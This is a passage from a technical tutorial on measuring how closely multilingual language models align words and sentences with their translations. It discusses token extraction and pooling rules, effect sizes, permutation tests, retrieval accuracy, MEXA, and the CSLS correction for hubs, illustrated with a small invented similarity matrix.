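A researcher can also compare words in context, using a sentence and its translation. Cao and colleagues did this with proceedings of the European Parliament. They used alignment software to estimate which words corresponded, once in each direction, and kept only the one-to-one pairs that appeared in both runs. This loses some correct pairs but removes many wrong ones. They also dropped items that were identical in both languages, such as numbers, and represented each word by the vector of its last subword.

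In the retrieval test, finding the right word in the wrong sentence counted as an error. Multilingual BERT found 32.5 percent of words between Spanish and English but only 13.9 percent between Greek and English. Keeping only the first occurrence of each word raised the average from 24.1 to 35.3 percent, so in some of the full test's failures, the model had probably found the right word in the wrong sentence.

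Parallel sentences resolve the ambiguity of words like "bark", because both the word and its translation appear in their intended sense. But they also give matched words a shared context, which a random mismatched word lacks. If "ate" and "gegessen" both occur in sentences about an apple, their vectors may be similar partly because of the apple. A fairer mismatched word to compare with "ate" is another word from the same German sentence, such as "Apfel".

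Word position can have a similar effect in encoders like BERT, which add a vector for each position to the input. Dufter and Schütze aligned the tokens of parallel sentences in their two copies of English, which have identical word order. An untrained encoder scored 0.97 out of 1 when the copies shared position vectors, but only 0.02 when each copy had its own. Matched words can therefore get similar vectors from an untrained model just because they are at the same position in their sentences.

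### Which token to read

A word split into several subwords can be represented by the vector of the first subword, the vector of the last, or the mean of all of them. The first is a bad choice in a decoder because its vector can't reflect the subwords that follow. If the tokenizer splits "balustrade" into "bal", "ust" and "rade", the vector for "bal" is the same as for any other word that begins with that subword in the same context. A decoder hasn't received the whole word until the last subword, but in languages such as Finnish and Turkish that subword is often a grammatical ending. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared these three options and the mean over the whole sentence in several language models, and the mean over the word's own subwords gave the most consistent results.

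The same limitation applies to sentences, because early tokens in a decoder can't draw on later ones. One remedy is to feed the sentence in twice and read only the second copy, where every token can draw on the complete first copy. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested why this works by preventing the second copy from attending to the first. The score on sentence similarity fell from 68.0 to 54.3. However, repetition did not always help in their search tests, and it doubles the length of the input.

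The last token of a sentence can draw on everything before it, but training optimises its final-layer vector to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger that breaks off at "the CEO said the deal was". Any other text that makes "done" or "complete" just as likely to come next can have a similar final-layer vector, even if it means something different. An unfinished English sentence needs an English word next, and its Spanish translation needs a Spanish one, which can push the two vectors apart in the final layers. Almost any sentence can follow a full stop, so unrelated texts that end with one may have similar vectors.

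The first token causes a different problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few numbers in a decoder's hidden states can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these extreme values occur at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They hardly depend on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a feed-forward network in one of the early layers adds the extreme values, later layers pass them on, and a network near the end cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32, which includes all the middle layers where researchers usually look for shared meaning.

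One such token can dominate a mean. Take two unrelated sentences of 20 tokens each, and suppose that the first token has the same vector of length 1,000 in both, while the other vectors have length 10 and lie at right angles to it. Together, those 19 vectors add up to a length of 190 at most. The cosine of the two means is then at least

$$\frac{1000^2-190^2}{1000^2+190^2}\approx 0.93$$

even if the remaining parts of the sentences point in exactly opposite directions.

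In models that have a start marker, leaving it out of the mean avoids the worst of this problem. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), Llama and Mistral models begin every text with such a marker, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. In a Qwen model, a bare one-token word is therefore in the first position, and "dog", "perro" and "mesa" may all have nearly the same vector. The signs are unusually long vectors and cosines close to 1 for every pair. Placing a carrier before the word moves it out of the first position. The last-token rule can have the same problem, because the last token of a one-sentence text is usually its first full stop. Running the test with and without final punctuation shows whether this affects the results.

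### Pooling a sentence

The plain mean gives each of a sentence's $T$ tokens the weight $1/T$. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed a position-weighted mean for decoders, which gives later tokens more weight because they have received more of the sentence:

$$\mathbf{e}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbf{h}_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$. With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

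A simplified decoder shows why the plain mean favours the beginning of a sentence. Suppose each token's vector is an equal mixture of the content of that token and all earlier ones. In a three-word sentence with one token per word, the first vector contains only the first word, the second is half the first word and half the second, and the third is one third of each word. The three words then contribute 61, 28 and 11 percent of the plain mean. They contribute 50, 33 and 17 percent of the position-weighted mean, so the bias is smaller but still present. The last token's vector contains equal shares of all three. Real attention is far from equal, and the last token may retain little of a distant word.

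The choice can also reverse a result. The table below illustrates this with invented two-dimensional hidden states for an English sentence, its Spanish translation and an unrelated Spanish sentence.

| | English | Translation | Unrelated | Cosine with translation | Cosine with unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (6, 0) | | |
| Token 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | | |
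| Token 3 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | | |
| Plain mean | (2, 1.67) | (0.67, 3.67) | (3, 0.67) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Position-weighted mean | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Last token | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In this example, only the position-weighted mean matches the English sentence with its translation. The plain mean fails because the English sentence and the unrelated sentence have the same large first vector, and the last token fails because those two sentences also have the same final vector. With different numbers, another rule could work best.

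Experiments on decoders also disagree about the best rule, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the models were trained. Ding and colleagues tested general-purpose decoders, without further training, on English search tasks. On a collection of scientific claims, Mistral 7B scored 42.1 out of 100 with the plain mean and 0.4 with the last token. Gemma 2 9B scored 49.1 with the mean and 17.6 with the last token. Last-token scores also fell sharply as texts grew longer. Ding and colleagues suggest that a word can influence the mean through every position after it, but the last token through only one position.

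Training a model to produce text vectors can reverse the order, putting the last token ahead of the mean. *M3DR* (2025) trained versions of Gemma 3 for multilingual document search, and the last token scored 49.3 against 35.9 for the mean. After *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained a small Llama model to sort documents, the two methods differed by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such training can teach a model to summarize the text in whichever position the researcher reads. A survey, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), calls last-token pooling the most common choice for decoders, but its popularity in trained search models is a weak reason to use it on an unmodified model.

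The widest comparison, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), found smaller differences. It tested 19 pooling rules on three decoders by training probes to recognise 17 features of English passages, such as an academic tone. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the feature above one without it. The best rule, which combines several windows of text, averaged 0.780, and the last token averaged 0.764. On features of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11. The plain mean was in the leading group, and the first token was among the worst. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens, so the last token may do better on single sentences.

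*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence closest to translation equivalence. It measures how often a sentence and its translation are more similar to each other than to any mismatched sentence, and correlates this score with nine decoders' results on question-answering tests in the same languages. On FLORES sentences, the average correlation was 0.93 for both the position-weighted mean and the last token. On Bible verses, it was 0.88 for the weighted mean and 0.77 for the last token.

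Kargaran and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. In one large training corpus, documents containing exact Bible sentences were on average 92 times more common than documents containing exact FLORES sentences. At the end of a familiar verse, the last token may mostly encode the memorised next word. They did not include the plain mean in this comparison. Muennighoff found that the weighted mean outperformed both the plain mean and the last token, but only after training the model on English sentence pairs. The case for matching translations in unmodified decoders with position weights, rather than a plain mean that excludes the start marker, therefore rests mainly on the argument about early tokens.

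### Unequal splitting between languages

Tokenizers usually split words in languages with little training text into more pieces than English words, and this can lower those languages' scores. Suppose "dog" is one token and its translation is three. The last piece has the same vector as "dog", and the other two have vectors of equal length at right angles to it and to each other. The last-subword rule then gives a cosine of 1 between the two words, but the mean gives $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. If the last piece is a plural ending that carries little of the noun's meaning, the mean can give the higher value. A difference between Spanish and Swahili scores may therefore partly reflect how the extraction rule handles words split into several pieces.

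Whole sentences have the same problem. If a researcher includes the start marker in a plain mean, it gets a tenth of the weight in a ten-token English sentence but a twentieth in a twenty-token translation. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) averaged over whole prompts because token-by-token comparison is very sensitive to differences in how text is split into tokens, though they acknowledge that averaging hides differences between individual tokens.

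Later layers can partly compensate for differences in tokenization. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code so that its content stayed the same but its tokens changed. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two versions was near 0 at the input, then rose and levelled off in later layers. Familiarity with the text also matters. Kargaran and colleagues found that Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 matched Arabic to English better when the Arabic was in Arabic script than in Latin letters, even though Llama 1's tokenizer breaks Arabic script into almost single characters. Among languages with very little training text, however, those in Latin script tended to score higher, probably because the tokenizer splits them less.

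Researchers can check for this bias by plotting similarity against the number of tokens per word. Keeping only words that are single tokens in both languages removes the difference in splitting, but these words are mostly common, and more of them may share a spelling across the two languages.

It is safer to repeat the whole test, including the baselines, under at least two extraction rules that have different weaknesses and were chosen before seeing any results. For words, one rule could take the vector of the last subword in a carrier sentence, and the other could average the word's subword vectors in each of ten or more natural sentences, then average across the sentences. For sentences, the last token and a position-weighted mean that excludes the start marker make a useful pair. If Spanish scores higher than Swahili under both rules, the difference is less likely to come from the extraction.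 If the order changes, the researcher should report both results and not rank the languages.

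## Measuring the gap with effect sizes and retrieval scores

Once every word has one vector, a researcher can compute the cosine similarity between each English word and each Spanish word and put the results in a similarity matrix. The common scores all summarise this matrix, but they can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. The invented matrix below is small enough to check every score by hand. The matched pairs are on the diagonal, in bold.

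| | perro | gato | casa | agua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | **0.82** | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.80 | **0.85** | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| house | 0.69 | 0.70 | **0.81** | 0.72 |
| water | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | **0.80** |

The matrix has one deliberate fault: "dog" is closer to "gato" (cat) than to "perro".

### The mean gap

The simplest score is the average matched similarity minus the average mismatched similarity. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine of English word $i$ and Spanish word $j$, and there are $n$ words in each language, the mean gap is

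$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_{ii}-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} c_{ij}$$

The four matched values average 0.820 and the twelve mismatched values average 0.719, so the gap is 0.101.

Papers differ in what they subtract to calculate the gap. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* used as many mismatched pairs as matched ones, which is quicker but noisier than using all the mismatched pairs. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, subtracted the average of the whole matrix, including the matched values. This multiplies the gap by $(n-1)/n$. The difference is negligible with their 1,012 sentences, but on the small matrix it reduces the gap from 0.101 to 0.076.

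Subtracting the similarity between unrelated sentences is essential. For each of 116 languages, Kargaran and colleagues computed the average cosine between English sentences and their translations, and between English sentences and unrelated ones. Across languages, the two averages correlated at 0.92 in the decoder Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1. A language with a high average for translations therefore usually had a high average for unrelated sentences too, and a ranking of languages by raw cosine would mostly reflect how close all their sentences lie to English.

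A gap of 0.101 is still hard to interpret by itself. It would be large in a model whose cosines all fall within a narrow range, and modest in one whose cosines range from −0.2 to 0.9. Idris and colleagues compared three encoders for African languages. The encoder with the largest average gap, 0.035, was the worst at finding names in one language after learning from another, although within each encoder larger gaps went with better results. Mean gaps are therefore best for comparing languages within one model.

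### Effect sizes

An effect size divides the gap by some measure of spread, which removes the dependence on scale. The usual choice is Cohen's $d$, which divides by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar{c}_{\text{matched}}-\bar{c}_{\text{mismatched}}}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

The $n_1=4$ matched values have a standard deviation $s_1$ of 0.022, and the $n_2=12$ mismatched values have a standard deviation $s_2$ of 0.050. The pooled standard deviation is 0.046, so $d$ is about 2.2.

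The paired version first computes a separate advantage for each English word, which is its matched value minus the average of its mismatched values:

$$\delta_i=c_{ii}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}c_{ij},\qquad d_z=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}$$

The advantages are 0.077 for "dog", 0.120 for "cat", 0.107 for "house" and 0.100 for "water". Their average is again 0.101, but their standard deviation is only 0.018, so $d_z$ is about 5.6.

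Other divisors give different effect sizes. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) recommends Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of only one group, when the two groups have very different spreads. That applies here, since the mismatched values vary more than twice as much as the matched ones.

| Effect size | The gap of 0.101 divided by | Result |
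|---|---|---|
| Glass's Δ, mismatched spread | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.046 | 2.2 |
| Glass's Δ, matched spread | 0.022 | 4.7 |
| Paired $d_z$, by English word | 0.018 | 5.6 |
| Paired $d_z$, by Spanish word | 0.005 | 20.2 |

The last row uses the same formula as the row above it, applied to columns instead of rows. By chance, the four Spanish words have almost equal advantages, so the divisor is tiny. With so few words, a paired effect size is weak evidence about the model.

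Even with many words, the paired value, $d_z$, is usually larger than Cohen's $d$, for two reasons. Averaging each row's mismatched values hides their variation. For example, the average for "dog" includes both 0.84 and 0.69. Subtracting within a row also removes anything that raises or lowers all of a word's similarities together, such as a vector that lies close to every other vector. In the small matrix, the matched values and the row averages correlate at 0.64. If they were uncorrelated, $d_z$ would be about 3.3 instead of 5.6. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) shows that $d_z$ grows without limit as this correlation approaches 1. The paper describes $d_z$ as a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistent a difference is, whereas Glass's Δ measures the size of the difference relative to the spread of the data.

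Longer lists can also inflate $d_z$. An average over 999 mismatched partners varies less from word to word than an average over three, so the divisor can shrink while the gap stays the same.

A researcher who reports only "an effect size of 5.6" thus leaves out information that readers need. Lakens gives an example with two sets of scores that average 7.7 and 8.7. The share of variance explained, another common effect size, is 0.71 if the same people produced both sets and 0.26 if different people did. A good practice is to give the formula and report both kinds of value, as *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, does for its paired comparisons.

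Small samples make both kinds of $d$ too high on average. The standard correction multiplies $d$ by $1-3/(4m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of degrees of freedom, which is 14 for the pooled version and 3 for the paired one. This reduces the pooled $d$ from 2.2 to 2.1 and the paired $d$ from 5.6 to 4.0. It does not correct for the dependence between similarities that share words, which matters more here.

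Psychologists often call a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The statistician Jacob Cohen, who proposed these labels, acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out. The labels are even less useful for hidden states. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for psychological data, notes that $d$ rarely falls outside −3 to 3 in practice. A $d$ computed from a language model's similarities can easily fall outside that range, because the researcher chooses the items and can make their spread very small.

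The effect size $d$ depends heavily on which words are in the matrix. Removing "cat" and "gato" raises the gap only slightly, from 0.101 to 0.108, but it eliminates the two highest mismatched values, and $d$ rises from 2.2 to 6.3. The vectors of the remaining words are unchanged, so $d$ rose only because the test became easier.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Kallini and colleagues also used Cohen's $d$, but they compared tokens with similar meanings in two languages with tokens with different meanings. Their values are not on the same scale as a $d$ that compares dictionary translations with shuffled pairs. The best references for an effect size are the values the same formula gives for the same items in an untrained copy of the model, or in another language.

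### The probability of superiority

A more intuitive score is the probability that a randomly chosen matched value is higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. Statisticians call it the probability of superiority or the common language effect size. It is 0.5 if the two groups overlap completely and 1 if every matched value is higher than every mismatched one.

The matrix has 4 matched and 12 mismatched values, which make 48 comparisons. The matched value 0.85 exceeds all 12 mismatched values, and 0.82 and 0.81 each exceed all but 0.84. The matched value 0.80 exceeds 10, is below 0.84 and ties with the 0.80 for "cat" and "perro". Counting 1 for each comparison in which the matched value is higher and 0.5 for the tie gives 44.5 out of 48, or 0.93. *Not normal* leaves ties out, which gives 44 out of 47, or 0.94.

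If both groups have normal distributions with equal spread, the probability can also be calculated from Cohen's $d$ as $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.94 here. Lakens divides the gap by the square root of half the summed variances, which would give more than 0.99 for this matrix. The divisor should be the square root of the full sum, because that sum is the variance of the difference between two independent values. Counting the pairs avoids this problem and doesn't require normal distributions, which is useful because similarities often aren't normally distributed.

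The count depends only on the order of the values, so a model whose cosines fall in a narrow range can get the same score as one whose cosines are spread out. But the count compares every matched value with every mismatched value, even when the two pairs have no words in common. The 0.80 for "water" and "agua" is counted as lower than the 0.84 for "dog" and "gato", although a search for the translation of "water" would never compare them. If some words have high similarity to everything, the score can be low even when each word's translation is its nearest neighbour.

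### Testing significance

An ordinary t-test treats the 16 values in the matrix as independent and gives $t=3.8$, with a p-value of about 0.002. This greatly overstates the evidence because the values share word vectors. The vectors for "dog" and "gato", for example, each contribute to three mismatched values. If "gato" happens to lie close to all the English words, all its values rise together. A matrix built from only 1,000 words per language has 999,000 mismatched values, and almost any gap would be significant in a t-test.

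A permutation test solves this by keeping the matrix fixed and changing only which Spanish word counts as the translation of each English word. Four words allow $4!=24$ assignments. The researcher computes the gap for each one and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the true assignment's. Here the true assignment has the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. That is the lowest p-value possible with four words, while five words would allow a minimum of 1/120, or about 0.008.

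Ten words already allow 3.6 million assignments, so researchers draw a random sample of them. If $b$ of $m$ random assignments have a gap at least as large as the true one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The added 1 counts the true assignment itself and prevents a p-value of exactly zero. The random assignments should include those that leave some words with their correct translations. A researcher building a set of mismatched pairs should remove any correct pairs, but excluding these assignments from the permutation test would make the true assignment look more unusual than it is.

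Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare matrices of similarities between brain responses. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls it a stimulus-label randomization test and recommends it as a valid option when there are too few participants to generalise to a population. Similarly, a permutation test on one trained language model supports a conclusion only about that model, so testing a claim about a training method requires several models trained from different random starting points.

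A significant result can also come mostly from differences between broad categories of words. In the small matrix, the second-best assignment swaps the two animals, pairing "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Its gap is 0.091, almost as large as the gap for the correct translations. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between animals and other things, and very little from the difference between dogs and cats. To test the finer distinction, a researcher can shuffle translations only within groups of related words. The matrix allows only four such assignments (swapping the animals, swapping "casa" and "agua", both or neither), so the p-value can't fall below 0.25, and a real test needs many words in each group.

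To estimate how precise the gap is, which a p-value doesn't show, the researcher bootstraps over words. Each round draws $n$ English words at random with replacement, along with their translations, and recomputes the gap from the corresponding rows and columns. The middle 95 percent of the results from several thousand rounds form an approximate confidence interval. Resampling the individual similarities instead would wrongly treat values that share a word as unrelated, as the t-test does.

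Drawing with replacement can select "dog" twice in one round. The cell that pairs the first "dog" with the second "perro" then looks mismatched but contains a matched value, so the mismatched average must exclude such cells. To compare two languages, such as Spanish and Swahili, each round should use the same English words for both and record the difference between the gaps.

Researchers can check such a procedure on data where the right answer is known. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* does this for brain data by simulating data for which the null hypothesis is true and counting false positives. For translations, they can shuffle the labels, run the whole test, and repeat this many times. If more than about 5 percent of the runs give a p-value below 0.05, the test is flawed.

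### Retrieval accuracy and MEXA

Retrieval accuracy is the share of items whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their translation. Many papers call it precision at 1, or P@1. In the matrix, the matched value is the highest in its row for "cat", "house" and "water". For "dog", the highest value is 0.84, under "gato", so the score is 3 out of 4.

Retrieval in the reverse direction, from Spanish to English, uses the highest value in each column. The nearest English word to "perro" is "dog", with 0.82 against 0.80 for "cat". The other three Spanish words are also nearest to their translations, so the score is 4 out of 4. The two directions give different scores because nearest neighbours are not always mutual. The nearest Spanish word to "dog" is "gato", but "gato" is nearer to "cat" than to "dog". Researchers who report only one direction should therefore specify which one.

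MEXA requires success in both directions at once:

$$\text{MEXA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(c_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},c_{ji}\}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A matched value counts only if it is the highest in both its row and its column. Without $c_{ji}$, the formula would give retrieval accuracy from English to Spanish. "Dog" fails because of its row, so MEXA is 3 out of 4. MEXA can't be higher than the lower of the two directions' accuracies, and it can be much lower because different items may fail in each direction. If both accuracies are 80 percent, MEXA can be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

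Retrieval scores don't reflect how narrowly an item succeeds or fails, so "dog" failing by 0.02 counts the same as a failure by 0.5. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, consider this an advantage because they care about whether the model ranks the translation first, not about the exact distance. Researchers who want to give credit for near misses can use precision at 5, which accepts a translation anywhere among the five nearest neighbours, or the mean reciprocal rank. The correct word for "dog" comes second, so the mean reciprocal rank from English to Spanish is (½ + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.875.

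Precision at 5 also helps when a dictionary omits correct answers. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) used fixed word vectors to translate English words into Esperanto, and scored the results against a dictionary that didn't account for words with several meanings. One method scored 28.2 percent for precision at 1 and 46.5 percent for precision at 5. Some of that increase could come from words for which the method ranked a correct but unlisted translation first.

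The code should count ties as failures. If a model gives every word the same vector, all the similarities are equal, and a test that uses "at least as high as" instead of "higher than" would report perfect accuracy. The same thing can happen if a program picks the first of several equal candidates and the correct one is always listed first.

### Chance and the choice of candidates

A random guess among $n$ candidate translations is right with probability $1/n$. In MEXA, the similarity of a matched pair must exceed $2(n-1)$ others, so with random similarities it succeeds with probability $1/(2n-1)$. This is 1 in 7 for the small matrix and about 0.5 percent for the 100 FLORES sentences per language that Kargaran and colleagues used. They calculate that a random matrix of that size has a probability of 0.00016 of scoring 5 percent or more.

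This calculation rules out pure chance, but shared names or tokens can still raise the score, so an untrained copy of the model gives a more realistic minimum. One hundred sentences may also be too few to compare languages. A score of 50 percent on 100 sentences has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 60 percent. Ranking two languages that score 52 and 57 percent would require more sentences, or at least a sentence-by-sentence comparison.

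Adding candidates makes retrieval harder even if the model stays the same. Suppose a translation has a 99 percent chance of beating any one rival, and the rivals are independent. Its chance of beating all of them is

$$0.99^{\,n-1}$$

If a correct translation has a 99 percent chance of scoring higher than any given wrong candidate, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks first 97 percent of the time with 4 candidates, 37 percent with 100, and about 0.004 percent with 1,000. Real accuracy usually falls more slowly, because some words' translations score higher than nearly all the wrong candidates while others score lower than many. Even so, retrieval from a long list can be poor when the probability of superiority is very high.

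Published tests use very different numbers of candidates. Kargaran and colleagues used 100 sentences, Liu and Niehues used 997, and Conneau and colleagues searched 200,000 words for the translation of each of 1,500 test words. Liu and Niehues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two general-purpose decoders, on all 1,190 directions between 35 languages. Average accuracy stayed below 50 percent in every layer, and languages with little training text scored less than half of the overall average. Both results are far above the chance level of 0.1 percent, but they would probably be much higher with 100 candidates. To compare two tests, a researcher can draw random subsets of the longer candidate list, each the same length as the shorter list, and average the scores.

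Retrieval scores depend as much on which candidates are in the list as on how many there are. Removing "cat" and "gato" from the matrix gives perfect retrieval in both directions. Adding "lobo" (wolf) and "zorro" (fox) might cause new failures for "dog" that fifty random words would not. A retrieval test compares the correct translation with every other candidate on the list, so it tests fine distinctions only if the list includes closely related words, such as other animals.

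Easy candidates can also hide differences between models. In the models of von Rad and colleagues, MEXA scores were high from layer 9 of 16 onwards with either of two contrasting tokenizers, and differed between the tokenizers mainly in the earlier layers. When scores approach 100 percent, a longer candidate list or more similar wrong candidates can show whether two models are equally good.

### Hubs and the CSLS correction

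In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of a great many others, regardless of meaning. Other vectors are never the nearest neighbour of any vector. Hubs lower retrieval accuracy because the same wrong word can rank first for dozens of queries.

Suppose the list of Spanish candidates also includes "cosa" (thing), whose vector has a cosine of 0.83 with each of the four English words. It becomes the nearest neighbour of "house" and "water". Since "dog" was already matched incorrectly, accuracy from English to Spanish falls from 3 out of 4 to 1 out of 4.

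Conneau and colleagues proposed a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. For each word, they compute $r$, its average cosine with its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other language. They then subtract both words' averages from twice their cosine:

$$\text{CSLS}(i,j)=2c_{ij}-r_i-r_j$$

A hub has high similarity to its neighbours, so its $r$ is high and all its corrected scores fall. With $K=2$, the average $r$ is 0.83 for "cosa", 0.77 for "casa" and 0.82 for "house". The corrected score of "house" with "casa" is 1.62 − 0.82 − 0.77 = 0.03, and its score with "cosa" is 1.66 − 0.82 − 0.83 = 0.01, so "casa" ranks first again. The correct translation of "water" also returns to first place, which brings accuracy back to 3 out of 4.

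In the original matrix, CSLS still ranks "gato" above "perro" as the translation of "dog". With $K=2$, the corrected scores are 0.005 for "gato" and 0 for "perro", and changing $K$ doesn't change their order. "Gato" is not a hub, because it is close to "dog" and "cat" but not to "house" or "water". The vectors don't separate the two animals well enough, and CSLS is not meant to fix that.

CSLS can substantially improve retrieval with real words. Conneau and colleagues tested it with $K=10$ on fixed word vectors trained separately for each language, after fitting a rotation between the languages. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

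| Task | Plain cosine | CSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Words, English to Spanish | 77.4 | 81.4 |
| Words, English to German | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Words, English to Chinese | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| Words, English to Esperanto | 22.1 | 29.3 |
| Sentences, English to Italian | 42.6 | 66.1 |

The results were nearly the same with 5, 10 or 50 neighbours, so researchers can use 10 without tuning the number. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS also improved retrieval with vectors from recent language models. The study also uses the CSLS score of a word's nearest neighbour to look for words that have no good equivalent in another language. Liu and Niehues use a related correction that divides the cosine by the average similarity to the neighbours instead of subtracting that average.

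Kargaran and colleagues are only partly right to argue that MEXA avoids the problem of hubs because it doesn't use the cosine values directly. Comparing values within a row and column does cancel a general rise in all similarities. But if one Spanish sentence is a hub, it can score higher than the correct translation in many rows, and all those items then fail. A low MEXA score may therefore come from a few hub vectors.

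A researcher can find hubs by counting how often each candidate ranks first. In a list of 1,000 words, a candidate that ranks first for 60 queries is almost certainly a hub. A large difference between accuracy with plain cosine and with CSLS also suggests hubs. Papers should report both accuracies, since changing the scoring rule can matter more than changing the model. CSLS scores from different word lists are not comparable, because adding a word to a list can change the neighbours of all the others.

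### Graded similarity tests

The scores so far treat every pair as either right or wrong. A graded test instead compares the model's cosines with human similarity ratings, such as those in Multi-SimLex, usually by Spearman's rank correlation. If no two values are equal, this is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k D_k^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D_k$ is the difference between pair $k$'s rank in the human ratings and its rank in the cosines.

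Suppose people rank the Spanish words by similarity to "dog" in the order "perro", "gato", "casa", "agua". The cosines in the first row give the order "gato", "perro", "casa", "agua". Two ranks are off by one, so $\rho$ is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 0.8. This row scores zero on retrieval, but it scores well on the graded test because the order is nearly right. Raising all the cosines by the same amount leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so the graded test needs no correction for a high average cosine.

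Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, used a graded test to study whether learning two languages at once confuses a model. They trained small GPT-2 decoders on about 100 million words of artificial conversations between parents and children. They trained some models on only English or only Spanish and others on both, mixing the languages by conversation, by speaker, by sentence or within sentences, depending on the model.

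The test pairs came from a 2017 word-similarity competition. Zeng and colleagues removed pairs containing words missing from the training text, which left 511 of the 978 English-Spanish pairs. They computed the correlation at every hidden layer and reported the best one. The table shows the English-Spanish results for a 39-million-parameter model trained on the full text and a 124-million-parameter model trained on only 20 million words. The results are averaged over three training runs.

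| Training text | 39 million parameters, 100 million words | 124 million parameters, 20 million words |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Spanish only | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Both, one language per speaker | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Both, language chosen at random per conversation | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Both, switching between sentences | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Both, switching within sentences | 0.40 | 0.21 |

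The English-only row refers to the models trained on the full amount of text. They provide a baseline for how much correlation similar spelling might produce by itself, since related words such as "music" and "música" often look alike. The English-only models scored almost zero. The Spanish-only models scored a little higher, so spelling may contribute something. The bilingual models scored much higher, and the amount of text affected them far more than the number of parameters did.

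Choosing the best layer on the test pairs makes all the scores somewhat too high. This can't explain the difference between bilingual and monolingual models, because the same choice was available for both, but it could affect small differences, such as the one between 0.45 and 0.50. The smaller training text contained fewer of the test words, which left 457 pairs, so the two columns aren't based on exactly the same pairs.

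Conneau and colleagues had tested their fixed vectors on pairs from the same competition and reached a correlation of 0.72 between English and Spanish, using a map fitted from a dictionary. This doesn't show that fixed vectors are better, because they trained on Wikipedia rather than simple conversations and reported Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, rather than a rank correlation.

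Human ratings also measure relatedness, which is slightly different from translation equivalence. A model could rank related pairs above unrelated ones and still confuse "perro" with "gato" as the translation of "dog" when the choice is close. A graded test therefore complements retrieval well, because retrieval scores only the top of each ranking.

### Which score to use

The choice depends on the question, and several scores can come from one matrix at almost no extra cost.

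| Question | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Are translations closer than other pairs on average? | Mean gap | Permutation p-value and an interval from resampling words |
| How much do matched and mismatched similarities overlap? | Probability of superiority | How the mismatched pairs were chosen |
| How consistent is the advantage from word to word? | Paired $d_z$ | Its formula, the number of words and the mean gap |
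| Can the vectors pick out the right translation? | Retrieval accuracy | Both directions, the candidates, and results with and without CSLS |
| Do an item and its translation pick each other? | MEXA | The number of items and the score of an untrained copy |
| Do the vectors reflect degrees of similarity? | Spearman's correlation with human ratings | The pairs removed and how the layer was chosen |

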